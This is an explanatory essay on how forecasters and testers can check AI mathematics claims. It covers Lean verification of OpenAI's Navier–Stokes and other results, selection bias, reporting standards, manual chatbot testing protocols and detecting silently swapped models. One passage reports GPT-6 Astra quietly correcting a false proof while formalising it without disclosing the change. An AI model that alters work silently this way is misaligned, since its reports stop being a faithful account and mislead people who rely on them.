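The first was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer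 checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

An outsider who wants to rely on a Lean proof has three things to do:

1. Run the code on a clean machine and see whether Lean accepts it.
2. Look for extra axioms and for the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a missing proof.
3. Compare the formal statement with the problem itself, since Lean proves only what somebody typed in.

Up to 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had completed these checks.

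A perfect Lean check doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

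Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of the same kind in the Navier–Stokes release. At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, and the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim that the Lean code does not verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code alone could therefore be enough to win a bet that an AI system would produce a valid proof, but not a bet that it would write a correct paper.

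By late November 2026, the major claims had reached very different stages of checking:

| Claim | What is public | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force (OpenAI) | Paper and Lean code | Clay Institute review under way; mismatches between paper and code |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Lean code | Five physicists satisfied that the code states the right problem |
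| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | Paper and Lean code | Experts studying it, without certifying it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge, with Claude) | Lean code and a four-page note | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Paper, without a data file that one step needs | Nobody can check it fully yet |

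The Clay Institute said that the first problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require that a proof be in print for at least two years and be generally accepted before it will consider a prize, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one. A question that resolves when the prize is awarded would therefore stay open years longer than one that resolves when a proof is accepted.

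OpenAI says its model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI had five outside physicists assess the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they compared the theorem's statement in Lean with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The written proof is 1,147 pages long and had not been published by then, and the physicists do "not claim to fully understand" it.

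The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Its Lean proof has the clearest outside endorsement in the table, because the organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library examined both the statement and the 17 million lines of code. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The organisations' certificate covers the mathematics, so it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

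### Human help and hidden failures

OpenAI described its staff's part in the Navier–Stokes proof in some detail. Staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of them. Many copies of the internal model, called agents, worked in groups, and staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups. After a related result on fluids without viscosity came out, staff moved agents onto Navier–Stokes and included that result in their prompts. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

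OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, which would mean the staff mostly managed the work. But deciding which ideas to pass on can still take mathematical judgement, and an outsider would need the prompts and logs to see how much. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in the headline but "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary below it.

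It is also hard to say which system found the proof. About 10,000 agents ran at once in the successful group, OpenAI switched them to a further trained version of the model partway through, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean code. On this evidence, a question about "an AI system under human direction" could resolve YES, but one about "a single model working without human guidance" should not.

Another dispute was about outside help. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related equations and had kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI said that nobody on its side had seen their work before it was public. It conceded in its announcement that it could not rule out that de-identified usage data had contributed to the model's training, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times reports that an internal investigation did rule out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders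 cannot check either statement, because the training data and the logs belong to OpenAI.

Failures are even easier to leave out of a report than help is. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems, each of which had supposedly seen no progress on its main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Ten solutions would mean a success rate of 50 per cent if it had tried 20 problems but only 1 per cent if it had tried 1,000, and the proofs would look the same in both cases. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so a correct proof doesn't show that the model came up with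 the method.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI disclosed with its 6 October release that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing on about 9 per cent of the problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. With one main result per family, that is about 156 results, or 4 per cent of the problems posed. Both estimates are rough, because some problems may have produced several families or none that OpenAI chose to release.

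The unchecked manuscripts needed corrections almost at once. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Those 17 are a little over 2 per cent of the release, but the share needing correction could be higher because reviewers had barely started.

OpenAI had dealt with selection differently in February. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that outside mathematicians chose, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared attempts at all ten. A fixed, outside problem set makes failures visible, but experts had to read the proofs to find out which ones worked.

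### What "credibly claimed" should mean

Some forecasting questions avoid testing by resolving based on the best result that anyone has "credibly claimed" by the deadline. This is practical when a model is closed, and the resolver doesn't have to reject a sound result just because outsiders can't repeat it. But the resolver must decide what is credible, often while traders argue on both sides.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after someone makes it equal the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the claim if it is true divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. Suppose a company would announce an Olympiad gold 80 per cent of the time if it had met the conditions, and 4 per cent of the time if it had not, perhaps because it had undisclosed help or lenient marking. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the announcement multiplies the odds that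 the company met the conditions by 20.

Christiano's 8 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.087. The announcement multiplies those odds by 20, to 1.74, which is a probability of about 63 per cent. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent rises to about 79 per cent. If independent graders and a full account of the conditions cut the chance of a false announcement to 0.4 per cent, the likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 200, and the probabilities become about 95 and 97 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same announcement can reasonably convince one person and not another, and why better documentation brings their estimates closer.

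A credible claim may also be true and beside the point. OpenAI's 25 per cent for o3 was credible, yet it did not describe the model that customers later received. A resolver should first ask whether the claim, taken at face value, meets the criteria, and only then whether to believe it. A question's author could write the standard out:

> A developer's claim counts if the developer names the system and the test, and states which tools the system had, how many attempts it made, what help people gave it and who graded the answers. The claim stops counting if an independent test of the same system under the same conditions contradicts it within 60 days.

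The last sentence would not have overturned o3's score, because Epoch AI tested a different version of the model under different conditions. It also would not help if the developer never lets anyone else test the system. To cover that case, an author can require the independent test and say what happens if it isn't done.

### Standards for reporting and outside assessment

Mathematicians have started asking AI companies for much of what such a rule would require. After OpenAI approached the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the institute began hosting an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The panel wants companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computation, and avoid using breakthroughs as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.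 The Leiden Declaration, which Gizmodo describes, addresses mathematics as a whole.

| Proposal | What it would require | What it would help a resolver judge |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory group, on disclosure | The model, the prompts and the computation behind each result | Human help and the version |
| Advisory group, on release | Repositories outside the company's control, formal proofs, and an account of how the company chose its problems | Selection and correctness |
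| Leiden Declaration | Disclosure of AI use, stricter peer review and public computing facilities | Human help and correctness |
| Charnock and colleagues | Deeper access for outside evaluators | What the model can do beyond the published examples |

OpenAI's October release met some of these demands. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes rules for revising and citing the papers, and the release included estimates of the computation used and statistics on attempted problems. But OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families and did not name the model. It also did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A resolver could therefore estimate a success rate but would learn little about human guidance.

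The panel and OpenAI differ over who should see results first. On 25 October the panel advised companies against choosing the mathematicians who receive a result early and present it to everyone else. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the panel warned of unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. A day later OpenAI announced expert groups for two of its new results. One group is examining the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. That group includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis.

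Very few people can assess a proof of this kind, and the people who proposed a hypothesis have good reason to look hard for mistakes in its refutation. The group also wrote that taking part did not mean certifying the result, and one member, Ryan Williams, said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would receive no pay. But a headline that lists famous reviewers can easily look like an endorsement. A resolver should look for a signed statement of what the reviewers checked, like the one the Lean organisations gave for the Riemann proof, and give no weight to names alone.

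Even under these reporting rules, the developer writes the log of attempts, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is complete. A stronger arrangement would have an outside group set new problems, agree with the developer beforehand on the number of attempts and the permitted help, and receive every output directly from the system. The developer could keep the weights private, but it could no longer choose the problems or decide which failures to publish.

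## Running the test by hand

Anyone who can open the app can run a test without the developer's help. The tester chooses the problems, types them in and publishes the failures along with the successes. The work is slow, and small decisions about how to word the problems or treat failed attempts can change the score. But specialists also test this way when a model has no API.

### Epoch AI's test of Deep Think

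In October 2025, Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on all 350 FrontierMath problems. Google commissioned the work, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI normally tests models through an API, with a harness that lets the models run Python code and submit answers. Deep Think had no API, so four employees entered the problems in the Gemini app over several days. They did not try to imitate the harness, because its main benefit is the Python tool and Deep Think could already run code in the app. Deep Think could also search the web.

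Each problem got one message and one reply. The prompt asked Deep Think to explain its reasoning and finish with a short Python function that returned the answer, so that Epoch AI's software could grade it. Formatting instructions can distract a model from the problem, so Epoch AI first tried the prompt on public sample problems. Deep Think did as well with the prompt as with the problem alone. For every problem, the evaluator saved the full reply, copied the code into its own file and took a screenshot to show that Deep Think mode was on. A second evaluator checked the screenshots.

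On the 338 problems that are not public, Deep Think scored 29 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 10 per cent on the harder Tier 4, both records at the time. Nineteen replies broke the required format, for example by leaving out the code or giving it twice. After seeing the replies, Epoch AI decided to give credit for the nine that clearly contained the right answer. Without those nine, the scores would have been about 26 and 8 per cent. The decision was fair, since Epoch AI had imposed the format for its own convenience and wanted to know whether the right answer appeared in the chat. But a bet on whether Deep Think would reach 28 per cent on Tiers 1–3 would have depended on a rule that nobody had written down.

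Epoch AI acknowledged that the scores are not fully comparable with those from its API tests, and that the evaluation provides little evidence about whether Deep Think can make interesting conjectures or apply a technique from one field to another. The app did not offer the model that had earned Olympiad gold, so the results cannot settle a bet about that model.

Epoch AI used a similar method to compare three slow, expensive settings: GPT-5 Pro, Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. Its staff entered 48 Tier 4 problems into each web app with a simple prompt and graded the answers by hand. All three models could search the web and run code. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, Deep Think five and Grok 4 Heavy fewer. Epoch AI did not consider the one-problem lead statistically significant, and the formatting decision changed Deep Think's Tier 4 score by at least as much.

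Testing the app can be worthwhile even when an API exists. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a manual test of GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website, which the staff ran because API requests kept timing out. The model solved 15 of the 48 problems. The two routes can also give different results, so a bet about what customers get from the app needs a test in the app. One puzzle asks how many trucks, each with a limit of 2,000 pounds, are needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds in one trip. The answer is four, because each truck can carry only 26 whole stones, although the total weight equals the limit of three trucks. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Grok 4 got this right ten times out of ten through the API but wrong about half the time in the web app. The author could not explain the difference.

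### The protocol

1. Fix the prompts and the scoring before the first attempt. Write down the exact text and what counts as correct, and show the scoring rule to both sides of the bet. Try the wording on practice problems that will not count. The rule should say whether a correct final answer is enough. Epoch AI gave Deep Think an Olympiad problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, and in four of ten attempts it gave the right number with completely wrong reasoning. It would pass four times under a rule that looks only at the number, and never under one that requires a valid argument.
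2. Record the date, time and place, the account's subscription plan, the model name exactly as the app displays it, and the mode, such as the level of reasoning effort. Take a screenshot of the menu for each attempt. If the app hides a setting, such as temperature, note that too.
3. Turn off memory and custom instructions, which are standing requests that a user has saved, such as "keep answers short". Testers can also avoid both by using the app without an account, as in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, but this normally rules out the paid models that most bets are about.
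4. Start a new conversation for every problem. Otherwise the model can see its earlier answers, and a comment on one puzzle may serve as a hint for the next.
5. Decide in advance what to do about timeouts, refusals and incomplete replies, and how many retries to allow.
6. Save the complete transcript straight away, including failed attempts. Copy the text instead of retyping it, and take a screenshot as well. A tester who has told the app not to store conversations should not expect to find them there later.
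7. Publish every attempt in the order it happened. If the problems have to stay private, publish the list of outcomes and give the transcripts to a neutral person.

A prompt sometimes turns out to be bad after the test has started. When MathArena tested Grok 4 on the 2025 Olympiad, the model often replied with just a final answer, although the task was to write a proof. The xAI team suggested a short prompt that it had used in training, and MathArena ran the test again. Grok 4 scored 12 per cent on the first run and 21 per cent on the second. MathArena rightly published both scores, so readers could see how much the new prompt helped. A bet should be resolved on the first run unless its criteria allow the company to suggest a better prompt.

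Complete transcripts also let testers correct marking errors. During its manual test of GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grading software, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers from earlier runs, and five models gained a point. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10 per cent. By the time a bet is disputed, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and saved answers may then be the only ones available.

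For the Lonpos question rewritten earlier, one entry in the log might look like this:

> Puzzle 7 was run in Chicago on 14 June 2027 at 10:32, using ChatGPT on the $200 plan at the highest reasoning setting. Screenshot 7a shows the model name. Memory was off, there were no custom instructions, and the standard prompt was entered in a new conversation. The first try ended in a network error after six minutes, with no answer. The second try produced a complete answer, but two pieces overlap, so the result is a fail. The transcript is in file 7b.

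### Timeouts, refusals and retries

When Deep Think did not reply, the evaluators tried again up to ten times and stopped at the first reply, whether it was right or wrong. This rule makes up for technical faults without retrying problems the model answered incorrectly. Nine of the 350 problems never got a reply.

A harsher rule can noticeably lower a score. In July 2025, Epoch AI, working under time pressure, ran Grok 4 on the 48 Tier 4 problems through the API. If a request failed because of a network error or a timeout, the problem went straight to scoring, usually as a wrong answer. This affected eight problems. Grok 4 solved one of the 48, or 2 per cent. If it had also solved those eight, its score would have been 19 per cent. That is very unlikely on problems this hard, but a low score is weak evidence of a model's ability when a sixth of the attempts failed for technical reasons.

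A tester can prepare for the common cases with a table like this:

| What the tester sees | What to record | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer, right or wrong | The answer | Score it and move on |
| A refusal or safety notice | Refusal, with its exact words | Leave the prompt as it is and apply the criteria |
| An error message, or nothing within the time limit | No response | Try the same prompt in a new conversation, up to the agreed limit |
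| An answer that stops partway | Incomplete | Treat it as no response, even if it was clearly going right or wrong |
| A notice that another model replied | Switched model | Follow the rule in the question |

The time limit should be generous. Grok 4 Heavy took so unpredictably long to answer that Epoch AI had two mathematicians assess the ordinary Grok 4 instead.

A tester should log refusals separately from wrong answers, even if both count as failures under the criteria, and should not try to get around the safeguard. Rewording a request until it passes the filter would change the test, as using robots did in Alexander's image bet, and may break the provider's rules. If harmless puzzles keep triggering refusals, the tester should tell the resolver, who can decide whether to clarify the question.

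### Web search

xAI commissioned Epoch AI's study of Grok 4, which also covered Grok 4 Heavy. Heavy had no API, and in the web app it was so inclined to search that it often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve. It even searched when given simple word problems. xAI suggested sampling the ordinary Grok 4 several times through the API and looking at the best solution, as a rough stand-in for Heavy. Epoch AI did not think its limited access to Heavy had done much harm to the study, which was about mathematical ability in general. But a resolver could not use a stand-in to settle a bet about Heavy itself.

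Epoch AI accepted searching in the Tier 4 comparison because the problems were not public and FrontierMath permits looking up mathematical papers. But a model may still find published work that makes a private problem easier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This solution would clearly count in a bet on whether the model can get the answer, but it probably shouldn't count in a bet on whether the model can work out the method for itself.

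A chat product may search the web even when search is switched off in the menu. The testers in the testicular cancer study did not activate any search mode in ChatGPT, but could not verify that it had never looked things up automatically. Links or a "searching" message reveal a search, but their absence is only weak evidence that none took place. In one case, Epoch AI could infer from Deep Think's failure on a problem that it had probably not searched. The problem, from the 2024 Olympiad, asks about "aquaesulian" functions, a word coined for it from the Roman name for Bath, the host city. A search for the word would almost certainly have found the problem, but Deep Think failed all ten attempts.

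New problems are the best protection against memorized answers. If only published problems are available, a resolver can use them as evidence of a weakness but should be wary of using them to establish a strength, because a correct answer could have come from memory. Epoch AI gave Deep Think ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, both published before the model's knowledge cut-off. Deep Think failed all 20 attempts. These failures are still informative because access to the solutions could only have helped it.

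### Costs and risks

Manual testing produces few results for the effort. If a plan allowed ten messages a day in a model's strongest mode, one person would need 35 days to try 350 problems once, and retries would take longer. Testers can get further when the limits are looser. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed form for a medical study, lists 450 chat sessions with five chatbots between 12 and 18 June 2025. That is still only 90 sessions per chatbot, which an API script could run in an afternoon.

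People also make copying mistakes. If a tester gets 1 per cent of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 48 problems is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38 per cent. One mistake would have been enough to erase GPT-5 Pro's lead over Deep Think. Software can cause mistakes too. In six of Deep Think's replies, the app showed two identical or nearly identical pieces of code that were not valid Python when copied, and the evaluators had to repair them by hand. A second person should compare the log with the screenshots, as Epoch AI's staff did.

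Each prompt also reveals a test problem to the company whose model is being tested. The company doesn't receive the official solution, but if the model solves the problem, the transcript contains the answer. As a precaution, Epoch AI set Gemini not to store the conversations or use them for training. Outsiders have to trust that this setting works as described. Because DeepSeek-V3.2's weights are public, Epoch AI could protect the problems by testing it on another company's servers, but a tester who has only the developer's app can't do this.

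It is uncertain how much prior exposure to test problems helps a model. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, so it did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting, which would mean the model had learned the test instead of the skill. However, the comparison would miss a small advantage because both groups are small and may differ in difficulty.

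For a bet, it is safest to use each problem once. A puzzle typed into an app in March may no longer be private in June, so a tester who may need a second round should prepare spares. The tester can also prove that the puzzles did not change, without revealing them during the test, by publishing a cryptographic hash of the puzzle file when the bet begins. A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code. After the test, the tester releases the file so that anyone can recalculate the hash.

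A provider's terms of service may forbid shared accounts, scripts that operate the app, or certain uses of the outputs, and a tester who breaks the terms may lose the account halfway through the test. The tester should read them before the question opens, so that if they rule out part of the protocol, such as publishing transcripts, the question's author can change the evidence requirements before anyone bets.

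### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers often test chatbots through the same apps the public uses, usually to see whether the health advice is correct. In August 2025 the CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) Collaborative published a checklist for reporting such studies in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. The group had reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40 per cent reported basic facts such as the date of the test or the number of chat sessions or prompts. It then asked 531 clinicians, researchers, editors and others to rate possible requirements, and a panel of 48 settled on 12 items with 39 subitems.

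The group gives its reasons in a longer companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025). The table compares Epoch AI's report on Deep Think with the requirements most relevant to a bet. The report was not a medical study and did not have to follow them.

| CHART asks for | Reason | Epoch AI's Deep Think report |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and date of last update | Developers may update a model without announcing it | Name, but no finer version |
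| Route of access | The app's software can affect performance | Gemini app |
| Exact date, city and country | Models change, and availability varies by place | "Several days", with no dates or place |
| Full prompts | Wording affects the answers | Full template, but most problems are private |
| Separate conversations or one | Earlier messages influence later replies | One message per problem |
| All responses | Readers can check the marking | Saved, but only examples published |
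| Definition of a correct answer | Readers need to know what success meant | Right final answer in the chat |
| Whether the markers knew which model they were marking | Markers may favour a model | They knew, but software graded most answers |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | Both can bias a study | Google's commission disclosed |

The missing dates would matter most in a bet, because a resolver could not tell whether every attempt came before the deadline. Keeping the responses private is harder to avoid, since publishing them would reveal the test. The companion paper describes a related problem, that testers of closed models may not be free to share transcripts, and asks authors to report this as a major limitation.

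None of CHART's subitems mentions account memory, custom instructions or web search, so a bettor has to fill those gaps. CHART is also more flexible about refusals than the protocol above. If a chatbot declines a medical question or lists options without choosing one, the companion paper allows follow-up prompts, which researchers may apply in the same way to every model. In a bet, a follow-up is fair only if the criteria included it from the start, and it should ask for a clearer answer, not try to get around a safety refusal. CHART also covers only what researchers report, so a study with badly chosen questions could satisfy every item.

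Published checklists do not guarantee better reports. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 studies from the two years after ChatGPT's release, before CHART existed. Every study named its model, but only 28 per cent gave the exact version, 36 per cent the date of access, 41 per cent the full prompts and 23 per cent the number of attempts. TRIPOD-LLM, an earlier checklist for medical studies of language models, came out in July 2024. The share of studies with full prompts fell from 52 per cent before that date to 30 per cent afterwards, but the later period lasted only five months, so many of the researchers had probably finished their work before they could have used the checklist. People who write forecasting questions can be stricter than most journals by stating in the criteria that a result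 without its prompts, dates and transcripts does not count.

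## Checking which system answered

A log entry with the date and model name shows which product the tester selected, but the provider decides which model and tools run under that name and can change them without notice. Outsiders can detect some of these changes with statistical tests, but the strongest methods need a copy of the model, which nobody outside the developer has when the weights are private.

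### What one name can cover

In an API, a model usually has two kinds of name. A snapshot name, which often includes a date, refers to one fixed version. An alias, such as gpt-5, points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. DeepSeek has kept the alias deepseek-chat available since May 2024 but has pointed it to several successive versions of its model, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) describe in *Silent Updates*.

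Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offered versioned model names, but only two published a central list of the version each alias currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind the API is the one the developer evaluated for safety, and none disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request. The scores cover only what outsiders can see, so a developer may still keep exact records and be able to answer a resolver who asks.

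A provider can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

Anyone who recorded a failure by "GPT-5" on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched it, may have tested one of its weaker variants. ChatGPT had a new router, software that assigns each prompt to one of several models, and it broke for part of that day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust how the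 router chooses and, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), to make it clearer which model is answering.

The name "GPT-5" was ambiguous even when the router worked. In a complaint quoted by Willison, Ethan Mollick pointed out that people who did not pay for and select a stronger mode sometimes got one of the worst models available, and that the model could change within a conversation. In the rankings Mollick cited, GPT-5 ranked first at high reasoning effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

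A tester cannot detect a router by counting successes. Suppose a strong variant solves a puzzle 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent, and the router picks the strong one at random for 30 per cent of attempts. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent. A single model with a 31 per cent success rate would produce the same counts.

Providers can also save memory by storing a model's weights as less precise numbers, which is called quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four open models from those of their quantized copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Most benchmark scores were also close. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, and its copy scored 77.8. Such a copy makes little difference to most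 bets. But the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from about 20 to 15 per cent, which could matter when a score is near the threshold.

### Asking the model what it is

Asking a model its name is not a reliable check, because the reply is generated text and a model cannot inspect the server it runs on. Cai and colleagues asked several open models about their identity, 500 times each. The replies gave only general information, such as the family name Gemma and the developer Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked directly about size or precision, the models gave correct details less than 5 per cent of the time, and often refused or made something up. A provider could therefore replace a large model with a small one from the same family, and the reply would probably stay the same.

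A system prompt can also change how a model identifies itself. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often, though a few replies contradicted the instruction. Developers may put a product name in the system prompt for innocent reasons, but the model then only repeats the name already on the screen. A dishonest provider could also recognise questions about identity and send only those to the genuine model. A correct name is therefore almost no evidence of which model is being tested, though a wrong name is a reason to investigate.

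### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A tester can easily mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a loss of ability. In an early study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They asked 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?" and told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. GPT-4's answers also shrank from about 820 characters to about four, typically just "No".

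On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. They then tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, neither of them small. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, and the June version called almost everything composite. Both versions would score about 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. In most cases the models had not done the division. The March version listed the possible divisors and then stated that none of them worked.

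Formatting caused the drop in the programming score. The June version put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but prevent it from running as submitted. Chen and colleagues had told the models to give only the code, so this was a failure to follow instructions, but it did not show that the programs were wrong. In a later version of the paper, they removed the extra text and ran the tests again. GPT-4 then scored 52 per cent in March and 70 per cent in June, whereas the earlier version had reported a fall of 42 points.

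Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the results to the way developers build these models. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Developers then fine-tune it regularly at much lower cost, and this can bring out some capabilities and suppress others. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the changes as requiring slightly different prompts. They had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability, but this doesn't show that it had lost none.

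Chen and colleagues later added a task, counting "happy numbers" in a range, whose results are harder to explain as changed behaviour. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1.) When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6 per cent in March and 35.2 per cent in June. The correct counts varied, so a yes-or-no habit cannot explain the fall. But without the instruction to reason, the score rose slightly, from 27 to 32 per cent, and the June version usually answered that there was one happy number. It had probably stopped doing the working, which again points to changed behaviour. Zou did not claim a general decline, and told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse.

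The June failures would count in a bet on what GPT-4 does with a fixed prompt, but they would not settle a bet on the best performance anyone can get from it. A check for drift should use questions whose correct answers vary, and score the content separately from the format.

### Model equality testing

Comparing accuracy can miss a change that leaves the scores alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare everything two sources tend to write, so they do not need to know the right answers. Their method has four steps:

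1. Choose a set of prompts. The main version used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and asked for a continuation of each.
2. Collect about ten continuations per prompt from each source, with the same length limit and sampling settings.
3. Compare the continuations of each prompt in pairs, and count the positions where both have the same token or character. Average the counts for pairs within source A, pairs within source B, and mixed pairs. The test statistic is the average within A plus the average within B, minus twice the mixed average.
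4. Calculate a p-value, which is the chance of a statistic at least this large if both sources were the same. To do this, pool the outputs, randomly relabel them A or B many times, and recalculate the statistic each time.

Suppose pairs of 50-token outputs agree at an average of 12 positions when both come from A, 14 when both come from B, and 9 when one comes from each. The statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sources ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be near zero. If 4 of 1,000 random relabellings give a statistic of 8 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester has good reason to think the sources differ.

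Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had deliberately altered. Ten samples per prompt were enough to detect the typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

These 11 endpoints did not necessarily serve worse models. Quantization, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented setting could also produce a difference, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems. Cai and colleagues warn that differences in serving software can greatly change the results, even at a reputable provider. Percy Liang, one of the researchers who tested the endpoints, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Their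 paper discloses this and says the company did not see the research before publication.

### What outsiders can compare when the weights are private

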